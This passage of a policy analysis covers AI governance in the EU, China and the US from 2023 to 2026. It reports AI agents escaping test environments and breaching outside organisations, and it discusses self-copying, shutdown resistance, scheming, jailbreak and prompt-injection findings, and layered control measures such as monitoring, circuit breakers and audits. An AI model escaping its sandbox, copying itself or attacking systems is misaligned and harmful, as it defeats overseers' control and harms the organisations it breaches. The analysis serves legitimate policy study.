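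The Commission can now demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, and order the company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, which took effect on 10 August, added detailed rules on how a company must give technical access to its model, how the Commission appoints outside experts, and how a company can respond to preliminary findings.

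### The agents that left their test environments

The Commission soon had a difficult case when OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

These incidents fall well short of loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, because people did not permanently lose the ability to stop the systems. But the incidents are much closer to it than anything the British government could report in 2023. They also involve institutional failure, because each company had built a test environment that its own model could leave.

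Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, warned in August that people could lose control of AI (The Express Tribune, *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control*, 2026). By 9 September the Commission had asked some leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) called this the first reported use of the Commission's new powers under the AI Act.

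In October it emerged that OpenAI and Anthropic had received such requests. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), they had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient. Officials were asking leading developers about outside evaluation, how they monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether the models can break out of the environments they run in.

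On 9 October the Act's scientific panel, made up of independent experts who advise the European Commission, held a special meeting. The Commission's *AI scientific panel* page lists the subjects as loss-of-control incidents, people's ability to monitor models, and AI that improves itself. The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, was the first executive director of CSER, the Cambridge centre on existential risk. The experts worried that companies were building ever more powerful models with inadequate safety practices and that many incidents might go unreported.

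Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that the investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. The Commission had not found that either company had broken the law.

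### Whether the Act covers an escaped test agent

The companies can argue that the Act does not cover the agents' escapes, because they happened during tests. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts a system into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He added that lawmakers never envisaged rogue agents escaping from tests.

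Legislators had good reasons for the exemption. Recital 25 mentions freedom of science, and few university groups could train an experimental model if they first had to hire compliance staff. The exemption also works well for ordinary products, because a defect such as a choking hazard in a toy can't hurt a child while the toy is still in the factory.

A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the AI Act in the testing phase, but that the Act would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Euronews reported that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

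The comparison describes the danger well but is weaker as a legal argument. The exemption in Article 2(8) depends on whether a company has released the model or put it to use, and a company whose agent escapes has not offered it to anyone. Legislators excluded "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but they were thinking of planned trials outside the laboratory, and an accidental escape would be hard to count as one.

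The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers to deal with systemic risks that may come from a model's *development*. Recital 114 also calls for evaluations before the first release and for measures throughout the model's lifecycle. These passages would mean little if everything before release were exempt. On this reading, the offence would be the failure to assess the risk, whether or not the escape itself was a breach. Bloomberg's sources described a case of this kind.

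Even this argument has a gap, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. The duties may never begin if a company never releases the model, and if it releases the model later, a court would have to decide whether they also cover the earlier tests. The companies' position would be much weaker if they had already released the models in the EU when the tests took place, because Article 2(8) exempts only work done before release.

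The timing may also help OpenAI. It disclosed its breach in July, before the Commission gained the power to fine on 2 August. The duties already applied, but OpenAI could argue that a fine for earlier conduct would be retroactive. The Commission might reply that poor risk assessment continued after 2 August.

#### Models that a company uses itself

Before the incidents, Pistillo (2025) of Apollo Research, which tests advanced models, had asked in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* whether the Act covers a model that a company uses internally but does not sell. Under the Act, a company puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system "for own use in the Union". A recital adds that a model counts as on the market once its developer builds it into such a system. So if engineers in an EU office used an unreleased agent to write code, the Act would arguably apply.

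The company might then invoke Article 2(6), which separately exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly, by analogy with EU chemicals law. Under that law, research counts as scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year, and research aimed at products is dealt with separately. On this reading, a small model trained to study deception would be exempt, but an agent that helps build the company's next product would not.

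This reading is plausible, though the analogy is loose, since science can also be done on a huge scale. The reading would help the Commission only if the escaped agents were already doing real work. Pistillo accepts that tests before any internal use are arguably outside the Act. The words "in the Union" are also a problem, because OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their development in California.

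#### A product law and a danger without customers

According to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026), Virkkunen said in October that the existing rules were adequate for rogue agents. She may be right if the courts accept a broad reading of Article 55. But the exemption follows naturally from a law about products. A biased hiring tool harms nobody until an employer uses it, and criminals usually need access to a model before they can misuse it. Duties that begin at release, with some testing beforehand, are early enough to address both dangers.

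An agent can escape before a company releases it. The risk may even be highest then, because the newest models have had the least testing and may run with fewer safeguards. China's 2023 measures on generative AI left a similar gap before release, but California's SB 53 expressly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models.

EU legislators could close the gap by making the duties of Article 55 begin when a training run is due to pass the computing threshold. EU law already requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations, which may be before training is complete. The amendment would still need a link to the internal market under the EU's treaties. That link would be fairly easy to show after an agent had broken into a platform with customers across the EU.

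## China's safety frameworks since late 2023

Up to late 2023, China's binding AI rules dealt mainly with what companies show the public. Since then, Chinese officials and standards writers have warned that AI might copy itself, gather resources and compete with people for control. So far, these warnings appear almost entirely in diplomatic statements and technical guidance, which no company has to follow.

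### The Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. He was speaking in Beijing at a forum of countries that take part in the Belt and Road, China's overseas investment programme. The Initiative is a statement of foreign policy and imposes no duties, even on Chinese companies.

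China's Global AI Governance Initiative, released on 18 October 2023, called for AI to remain under human control at all times and for countries to stop terrorists and organised criminals from misusing it. It also treated the conduct of other governments as a source of danger, objecting to those that form exclusive groups or disrupt the AI supply chain through "unilateral coercive measures". This objection was clearly aimed at the United States, which had tightened its chip export controls the day before.

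The *AI Risk Governance Report* (人工智能风险治理报告, 2024) by CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, highlights the Initiative's call to make AI safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer. The 2017 plan used the same formula, except for fairness. The government also proposed tests based on levels of risk, but left both the tests and the levels to later documents.

### The first Safety Governance Framework, September 2024

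The main follow-up came from TC260, the committee that writes many of China's technical standards for cybersecurity and AI. It works under the CAC, the internet regulator. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) is guidance without penalties. It sorts risks into two classes:

- **Inherent risks** come from models, data and the systems that run them. Examples are opaque reasoning, false answers, poisoned training data and hidden backdoors.
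- **Application risks** come from use. TC260 divides them into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks, which range from leaked secrets and cyberattacks to propaganda and discrimination.

The inherent class covers much more than danger from autonomous systems. It also includes the theft of models and foreign governments cutting off the supply of chips. TC260 put AI "becoming uncontrollable in the future" in the application class, as the last of the ethical risks, after discrimination and changing attitudes to work and having children. This placement is odd because a model could try to escape during testing, before anyone applies it.

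TC260 did not say who might cause some of the dangers it listed. It warned, for example, that AI can profile people by their behaviour and social status and label groups for unequal treatment. As in 2017, the list did not include the Chinese state's own surveillance.

#### Three meanings of losing control

TC260 also used "loss of control" for ordinary malfunctions in self-driving cars or power systems after an attack or improper use. A year later, the second version of the Framework warned of "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, meaning that such knowledge might reach terrorists.

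Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of AI loss of control in Chinese literature. According to the glossary, the Chinese term *shikong* (失控) can mean either that a system fails to work according to the rules or people's wishes, or that people lose the ability to operate and manage it. Only the second sense comes close to what Bengio and colleagues mean. Like *anquan*, the word therefore doesn't reliably show what a drafter fears, so a reader has to look at the scenario described and the remedy proposed.

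#### The remedy for uncontrollable AI

TC260 ended the Framework with a table that matches each risk to countermeasures. The only technical measure it lists for uncontrollable AI is that AI in government, critical infrastructure and other key sectors should have efficient emergency controls. Operators could use such controls to take back the part of a power grid that an AI system runs. They could do much less about a model that had copied itself to computers abroad, and the scenario TC260 described includes self-copying.

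Some of the general measures might help more. TC260 wanted AI systems above a certain level of computing and reasoning capacity to be registered with the authorities and protected throughout their life cycle. It didn't specify that level, whereas Biden's order and the EU's AI Act both set a figure. TC260 also said developers should test models in sandboxes and use reliable alignment algorithms. No alignment method had been proven reliable in 2024, so companies could treat the second measure only as a goal.

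Its passage on weapons follows Biden's 2023 executive order closely. Both documents describe AI that helps non-experts to "design, synthesize, acquire" and use weapons of mass destruction, then turn to cyberattacks that automatically find and exploit weaknesses in a wide range of targets. The drafters had almost certainly read the order. The overlap is a reason not to treat every line as a judgement about risk that originated in China, though the concern may still be sincere.

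### The Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025

China released the Action Plan at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, the same day Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. Like the Initiative, the plan is a diplomatic document with no legal force.

Most of the document concerns access to AI, including computing infrastructure, data, open-source technology and help for developing countries. Its proposed safety measures are risk assessment, testing, sharing information about threats, and emergency response. These would be sensible against almost any danger, so they are weak evidence of which one the government had in mind.

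The Action Plan is better evidence of how China divides its work on AI. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the new organisation would represent China abroad while the CAC concentrated on domestic regulation. It also predicted that the organisation would displace CnAISDA, the network China had recently set up as a counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. If so, China's main international body on AI would have a mandate mostly about development and access, with safety as one part.

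### What version 2.0 changed

TC260 and CNCERT-CC, the national computer emergency response centre, released version 2.0 of the Framework on 15 September 2025. The CAC guided the work, and contributors included Alibaba and Huawei. The CAC called it a "technical document" in its announcement, and Bengio and colleagues list it as voluntary guidance.

The new version has a third class, **derivative risks**, for the wider effects of AI on society and the environment. These include falling demand for labour, pressure on electricity and water supplies, and emotional dependence on chatbots. Most of these risks fit the category Zwetsloot and Dafoe call "structure".

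SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, describes two other changes in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. TC260 now grades risk on five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. It also organizes its advice by stage of a system's life, whereas version 1.0 had separate advice for developers, providers and users.

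On the most severe dangers, the two versions compare as follows.

| Danger | Version 1.0 | Its countermeasure | Version 2.0 | Its countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI may copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control | Emergency controls in key sectors | The same, perhaps after a sudden leap in intelligence | Final human authority; circuit breakers and "one-click control" |
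| Open-weight models | Flaws in a base model pass to models built on it | Protection against tampering; safeguards on sensitive output | Flaws spread and grow; criminals can train malicious models more easily | Better assessment of how flaws spread |
| Weapons knowledge | Non-experts may find it much easier to make and use weapons | Removing features people might abuse; tracing end use; keeping weapons data out of training | Models may learn weapons knowledge in training and retrieve more | Keeping weapons data out of training |

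#### Loss of control

The loss-of-control scenario changed little between versions 1.0 and 2.0 of the framework. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, quotes version 2.0 in English as warning that "it cannot be excluded" that AI will suddenly leap in intelligence, become self-aware and vie with humanity for control. The English version 1.0 said "there is a risk" of this. The Chinese text of version 1.0 already had the same hedge as version 2.0, but the translators left it out, so the newer English wording looks more cautious.

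The remedies changed more. TC260 added a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, and an appendix that puts human control first. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, quote the appendix's requirement that people "retain the final decision-making authority". The circuit breakers, which are for "extreme situations", might for instance automatically cut off an agent's access to a payment system once the agent makes an abnormal number of transfers.

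That improves on version 1.0 because a developer can build such a mechanism and an inspector can check that it exists. But the switch works only while the system runs somewhere the operator can reach and the system cannot disable it. A model that acquires outside resources and copies itself would fail the first condition and perhaps the second. Testing for these abilities before release would address this scenario more directly. TC260 recommended a national system for assessing AI safety, though Sheehan and Singer judged that China's evaluation of frontier risks lagged behind America's.

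#### Open weights and weapons

According to Sheehan and Singer, the passage on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, was the first authoritative Chinese discussion of their risks. They rightly found its countermeasure, assessing how flaws spread, unsatisfying. Such assessments may protect a bank that builds its chatbot on a faulty model, but they do not stop a criminal from downloading a model with no flaws and training it to write malware, and a developer cannot recall a model once people have copies.

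TC260 had a reason to be cautious about limiting the release of model weights. Chinese companies release many open-weight models, and version 1.0 of TC260's framework had recommended open-source technology as a protection against foreign supply restrictions. A limit would reduce the danger of misuse but weaken that protection.

TC260 now discusses weapons in more detail, explaining that broad training data may contain the basics of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and that a system with a retrieval tool can look up more. The main countermeasure that Sheehan and Singer quote, excluding sensitive data from training, was already in version 1.0. It doesn't prevent a model from retrieving and explaining a document that was never in its training data, so limits on retrieval or on the model's answers would also be needed.

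### Version 3.0 and AI agents

TC260 issued *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on 14 September 2026, again under the CAC's guidance. Its preface says that AI is moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks, which brings more automated cyberattacks and carries risks from cyberspace into the physical world. It adds that AI already shows signs of recursively improving itself, and calls for attention and vigilance over whether AI's speed and direction will exceed what people can foresee and control.

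In 2024 TC260 treated uncontrollable AI as a future danger. By 2026 it thought one of the mechanisms behind that fear was already visible. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) notes that the new version keeps the three classes of risk and sets out a separate framework for managing agents. The agent framework takes up about ten pages of the Chinese text, far more than the appendix on trustworthy AI.

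In an interview reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng (文禹衡), of the China University of Political Science and Law, said that the Framework is not compulsory, but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they deal with a company. A developer might therefore follow it for fear of how an official would later judge an accident. The interviewer said that version 3.0 prohibits some conduct in downloading and using open-source models. This would go beyond the assessments in version 2.0, but a prohibition in voluntary guidance deters few criminals.

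### What became binding

#### Chatbot tests and labels

The clearest legal requirements still concern content and data. Under the 2023 rules on generative AI, companies must assess and register many public chatbots before launch. TC260's requirements of February 2024 set out how to do the assessment and list 31 risks, mostly about political content, discrimination, commercial violations and people's rights. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. It also needs a set of questions the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked.

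While drafting these requirements in October 2023, TC260 also advised companies to be wary of AI that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. It offered no test for these abilities, so a model could pass the content tests without anyone checking whether it would resist a shutdown.

Of the proposals in Version 1.0 of the Framework, labelling AI-generated content progressed furthest into binding rules. In March 2025, the CAC and three other agencies issued measures requiring visible and hidden labels, with a matching compulsory national standard, and both took effect that September. The 2023 rules on synthetic media had already required some of these labels, so the Framework probably helped to organise this work rather than starting it.

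#### Laws and plans

The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026, adding an article on AI for the first time. The article commits the state to supporting AI research and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. It gives officials a firmer basis for later rules but places no specific duty on developers of powerful models.

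Emergency planning also binds officials more than companies. In February 2025 the Communist Party and the State Council issued a revised national emergency plan that covers AI safety. Two months later Xi told the party's Politburo that China needed early warning and emergency response systems for AI. But if developers do not have to report dangerous behaviour by their models, officials may learn of an emergency too late to use the plan.

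The 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, sets priorities for the whole government. In their recommendations for the plan, party leaders called for using AI throughout the economy, improving AI laws and ethical rules, and strengthening national security capabilities in AI and other new fields. Ministries have to pursue these aims, but the aims do not bind companies as a law would.

China still has no general AI law. The State Council included one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not 2025. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) reported in July that China intended to speed up AI legislation. Caixin's *China Will Accelerate Basic and Comprehensive AI Legislation* (中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法, 2026) reported the same in November and confirmed that there was still no unified national law.

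#### Standards and rules for agents

TC260 has moved faster on standards. Four months after version 1.0, it published a draft map of the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risk. TC260's draft practice guide on AI applications (2026) followed in January. Its contributors came from banks, technology companies and the health, education and emergency management ministries. This fits version 2.0's plan for regulators to adapt the grades to their own sectors, though practice guides are also only guidance.

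This guidance may first become law through rules for agents. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) reported in September that the government was turning its principles into concrete rules for agents, including one that users should keep the power to decide what an agent does. Such a rule would mainly protect users from assistants that spend money without permission. It could also make systems easier to stop if it covers agents working inside AI companies as well as those available to the public.

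The CAC acted sooner on emotional dependence on AI than on self-copying models. In December 2025, three months after version 2.0 of the framework listed emotional dependence as a danger, the CAC published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human companions. It can regulate these chatbots with its usual tools, such as warnings to users and duties on online services, but a rule on self-copying models would need tests and inspectors that it largely lacks.

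### A working concern or a diplomatic one?

There is a decent case that Chinese policymakers now take loss of control seriously. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the Framework is mainly for a domestic audience. They note that standards followed version 1.0, and that the CAC released version 2.0 during a domestic cybersecurity week and did not use it as China's showpiece at the United Nations the following week. They acknowledge some contrary evidence, including the official English translations and the stated aim of carrying out Xi's Initiative.

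Chinese specialists have also called the change substantive. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called version 2.0 a "major leap" because the framework's aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping AI under human control. The law professor Hong Yanqing wrote that version 2.0 had brought existential risks into policy. Wang's commentary appeared on the CAC's website, so it is better evidence of what the regulator wanted people to hear than of what the regulator would enforce.

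Concern about AI risk extends beyond the standards committee. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that warnings from Anthropic's researchers had drawn attention in China, where policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks. ChinaTechNews reports that the state security minister, Chen Yixin, called for stronger AI security, but also that the authorities see closed American models as a threat to national security. In worrying about a rival's models, the authorities are locating much of the danger in human intent, even if they also fear that those models might escape.

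The sceptical reading rests on enforcement. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) finds that catastrophic risk entered Chinese policy through non-binding documents, and cites research identifying content safety as the common theme of the binding rules. According to Geopolitechs, the government has become much more cautious about new AI laws, and the continuing debate among scholars appears to have little influence on policy. TC260 still names innovation as the first priority in version 3.0.

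China often issues guidance before it legislates, so the lack of binding rules is weaker evidence than it would be if law usually came first. The same 2025 paper cites Zeng, Liang and Zhang, who trace a move in Chinese AI governance from voluntary guidance towards a mixture of guidance and law. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. That has happened with labels, where the CAC already had rules, a political motive and a technology that companies could use. There is also a political motive for regulating loss of control, since a system that escapes human control also escapes the party's, but the CAC has no existing rules for it and companies have no technology they could use.

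On balance, loss of control has become a working concern for the people who write China's AI standards, but not yet for the officials who approve models. The view that China raises the issue purely for diplomatic reasons no longer fits the evidence well. The most informative change would be a small one, in which regulators add self-copying and resistance to shutdown to the tests a model must pass before registration, and extend those tests to models that a company keeps for its own use.

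## American and British policy, 2025–2026

Early in 2025, the American and British governments turned their attention to hostile users, foreign rivals and economic growth. Both removed the word "safety" from the names of their testing bodies, while Chinese standards writers were adding warnings about uncontrollable AI to their guidance. Loss of control reappeared in official statements in the second half of 2026, after AI agents had broken out of their test environments. By early December, neither government had legally required developers to address that risk.

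### What remained of Biden's order

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, ending the requirement that developers report large training runs and test results. Those reports had been the federal government's main compulsory source of information about models still in development. Three days later he signed a replacement order, which made it American policy to strengthen the country's "global AI dominance" and gave officials 180 days to write an action plan. He also wanted AI to be free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas", a complaint about how companies train their chatbots.

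The administration kept more of the rules on agencies' own use of AI. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced its 2024 memorandum with one that still requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before they use it, monitor it and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply and must stop using any high-impact system that does not meet the requirements, unless an official grants a waiver. The new memorandum drops most of the old wording on discrimination. The administration thus kept many of the safeguards against careless departments but abolished the reporting duty that covered a potentially uncontrollable model, probably because rules for agencies place very little burden on AI companies.

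### A testing centre for "demonstrable risks"

Vice-President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". On 3 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

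CAISI kept the institute's voluntary agreements with developers. Lutnick asked it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to check foreign models for hidden backdoors, and to oppose foreign regulation that burdened American companies. He did not list loss of control, and the word "demonstrable" partly explains the omission. An evaluator can quickly show that a model gives useful advice on making a toxin, but in mid-2025 nobody could point to a system that had evaded its makers outside an experiment. A centre that waits for such a case will therefore study loss of control only after something has gone wrong.

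In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. When tested with a common trick for getting past safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey hostile instructions planted in the material they were processing. These differences are large enough to matter to a bank choosing a model, but they are evidence of weak safeguards, which can result from a developer's neglect. They don't show that anyone in Beijing wanted the models to be unsafe.

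### Danger in America's AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which proposes more than 90 actions on innovation, infrastructure and foreign policy. It is a strategy, so it binds agencies politically but does not bind companies. Its passages on danger place the source in all three locations.

| Location | What the White House feared | Main actions |
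|---|---|---|
| Human intent | China overtaking America; theft of models; AI-assisted cyberattacks and weapons; faked evidence in court | Stricter enforcement of chip export controls; tests of American and Chinese models; DNA screening rules for federally funded researchers; a centre for sharing threat information |
| Institutional failure | Chatbots with an ideological slant; federal and state regulation; slow adoption by agencies | A political neutrality condition in federal contracts; repeal of burdensome rules; less funding for states with restrictive AI laws |
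| Autonomous systems | Models whose behaviour nobody can fully explain or predict | A research programme on interpretability, control and robustness; a hackathon to find flaws |

#### Rivals and malicious users

The firmest action against misuse concerns synthetic DNA. In its plan, the White House wanted to require every institution that receives federal research money to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, so that nobody can order the parts of a dangerous virus unchecked. A funding condition can bind laboratories, whereas most of the plan's measures direct agencies to study problems, convene groups or encourage action.

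The plan relied on export controls to deal with China as a rival, but the government soon departed from it. In August 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H20 chip in China in return for 15% of the revenue. In December he said it could also sell the much more powerful H200, for 25%. Supporters argue that these sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Whether they are right depends on how soon Chinese manufacturers can supply good chips in quantity. The sales mostly take business from Huawei if those manufacturers are close, but give China computing power it could not otherwise get if they are years away.

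On the day the plan was released, Trump signed an order with the same aim of spreading American technology. *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (White House, 2025) seeks worldwide adoption of American AI, standards and "governance models" to secure "continued technological dominance". On this view, the danger lies partly in other countries choosing Chinese systems.

#### Bias and regulation

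The Trump administration complained that institutions oversaw AI too much, whereas Villani and the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* had said they oversaw it too little. The administration asked agencies to find and repeal rules that slowed AI down, and to consider a state's AI laws when awarding discretionary funds. Its complaint only loosely fits the idea of institutional failure, since the harm is a delay in getting the technology rather than an injury from it. A delay can still hurt people, for instance if a regulator holds back a good diagnostic tool.

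The meaning of "bias" also changed, from discrimination in the *Blueprint* to developers steering chatbots towards a political view in the action plan. The White House told NIST, the standards agency, to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from its guidance on AI risk. A separate order the same day required agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The requirement has some force because federal contracts are valuable, but it is hard to apply because people who disagree about politics will also disagree about which answers are neutral. A government that judges neutrality can also push models towards its own opinions.

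#### Systems nobody fully understands

The plan acknowledges that even experts often cannot explain why a model produced a given output. The White House concluded that this makes such systems hard to rely on in defence or other settings where lives are at stake. In 2021, the national security commission had similarly treated unreliability as an obstacle to adoption.

The plan does not discuss a system that resists correction, but the research it asked for is close to what someone worried about loss of control would want. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was to lead a programme on interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model), control (keeping a model within limits even if it misbehaves) and robustness against attack. The White House attached no budget or deadline to this work and asked nothing of companies. The plan therefore included actions for all three locations of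 danger, but it backed only the first two with the government's power to buy, fund or forbid.

### State laws and stalled bills

The campaign against regulation first met resistance in Congress, where the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In December Trump instead issued an executive order setting up a team of government lawyers to challenge such laws in court. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as protection from the "inconsistent and costly" effects of differing state rules. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the lawyers have to win their cases or Congress has to act. In March 2026 Trump sent Congress a framework for national legislation. California's law on frontier AI had already come into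 force in January.

By contrast, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in federal tests before release, and would fine those who refuse at least $1 million a day. The bill lists loss of control and "scheming" (a system deceiving its operators) among the things to test for, which the four senators' 2024 framework did not. Congress has not passed the bill.

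A narrower measure did become law. The defence act of December 2025 required the Pentagon to set up a committee to study the future of advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence.

Developers have meanwhile tried to shape any eventual law. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that Anthropic had been circulating a draft bill in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The government could meet this standard for a model that gives clear instructions for a weapon, but would find it very hard to meet for one that might resist oversight later.

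### The cybersecurity order of June 2026

By 2026 AI systems had become good enough at finding software flaws to worry even an administration that disliked regulation. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He described adversaries who steal American technology and criminals who use AI to break into computers, and the remedies follow that description closely:

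- federal agencies had 30 days to take steps to strengthen their own cyber defences;
- the Treasury, with the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies, was to form a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs;
- the attorney general was to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to hack;
- the NSA's director was to decide, from a classified test of hacking ability, which models count as "covered frontier models".

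Developers can choose to ask whether a model is covered and to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. The final text rules out any compulsory licence or approval.

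Biden's definition of a dangerous model covered cyber capability, weapons of mass destruction and evasion of human control. Trump's order keeps only cyber capability, so it would not cover a model with modest hacking skills and a strong tendency to deceive its developers.

The part on crime has a similar gap. The main federal hacking law mostly punishes people who intentionally or knowingly access a computer. It suits cases where a thief directs an AI agent at a hospital, but fits badly when an agent leaves a company's test environment and attacks someone on its own, because there may be no person who intended the attack. OpenAI disclosed a breach of that kind the following month.

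The agencies finished the voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it a month later, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported. Keeping the classified test secret makes sense because its questions might help an attacker, but there is less reason to hide what companies have agreed to do.

### An accord on "super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page White House accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

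1. The company monitors a model's capabilities and alignment in training and use, and makes sure that it does not hack or enter systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator tests the controls from outside.
4. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

Suppose a company tests an unreleased agent in an isolated environment. Engineers would log every attempt to reach the internet, and the internal team would check that the logs catch them. An outside evaluator might then try to get the agent out, and the board would hear if the evaluator succeeded. These layers help because one group's mistake no longer decides the outcome.

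The first layer is the closest the Trump administration has come to locating danger in the systems themselves. It followed several disclosures by the signatories. Anthropic alone had reported four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems without permission. The other three layers treat these escapes as an institutional problem to be solved by better corporate governance.

Nobody outside the companies can enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms more bluntly: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to write the measures into law. A text already agreed by six important signatories would give legislators a decent starting point.

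That day Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, notes that the legal definition stayed the same, though Trump's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new one. In 2016 White House officials had used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical machine far beyond human ability. Under the new order the term includes even simple systems such as spam filters, so its appearance in an American document no longer indicates concern about loss of control.

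#### A weaker testing body

The accord might have mattered more with a strong public body to check the companies' work. CAISI's director resigned in July 2026 after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). The centre now has a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November it still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

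PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, though the centre is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. The account rests on unnamed sources. If it is right, a finding that embarrassed a favoured company, or the president, would have to pass through people with a reason to suppress it. But closer contact could also get an urgent warning to the president faster.

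### Chinese models inside American companies

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on Chinese models with downloadable weights. American companies were adopting these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and work well, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They wanted to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative.

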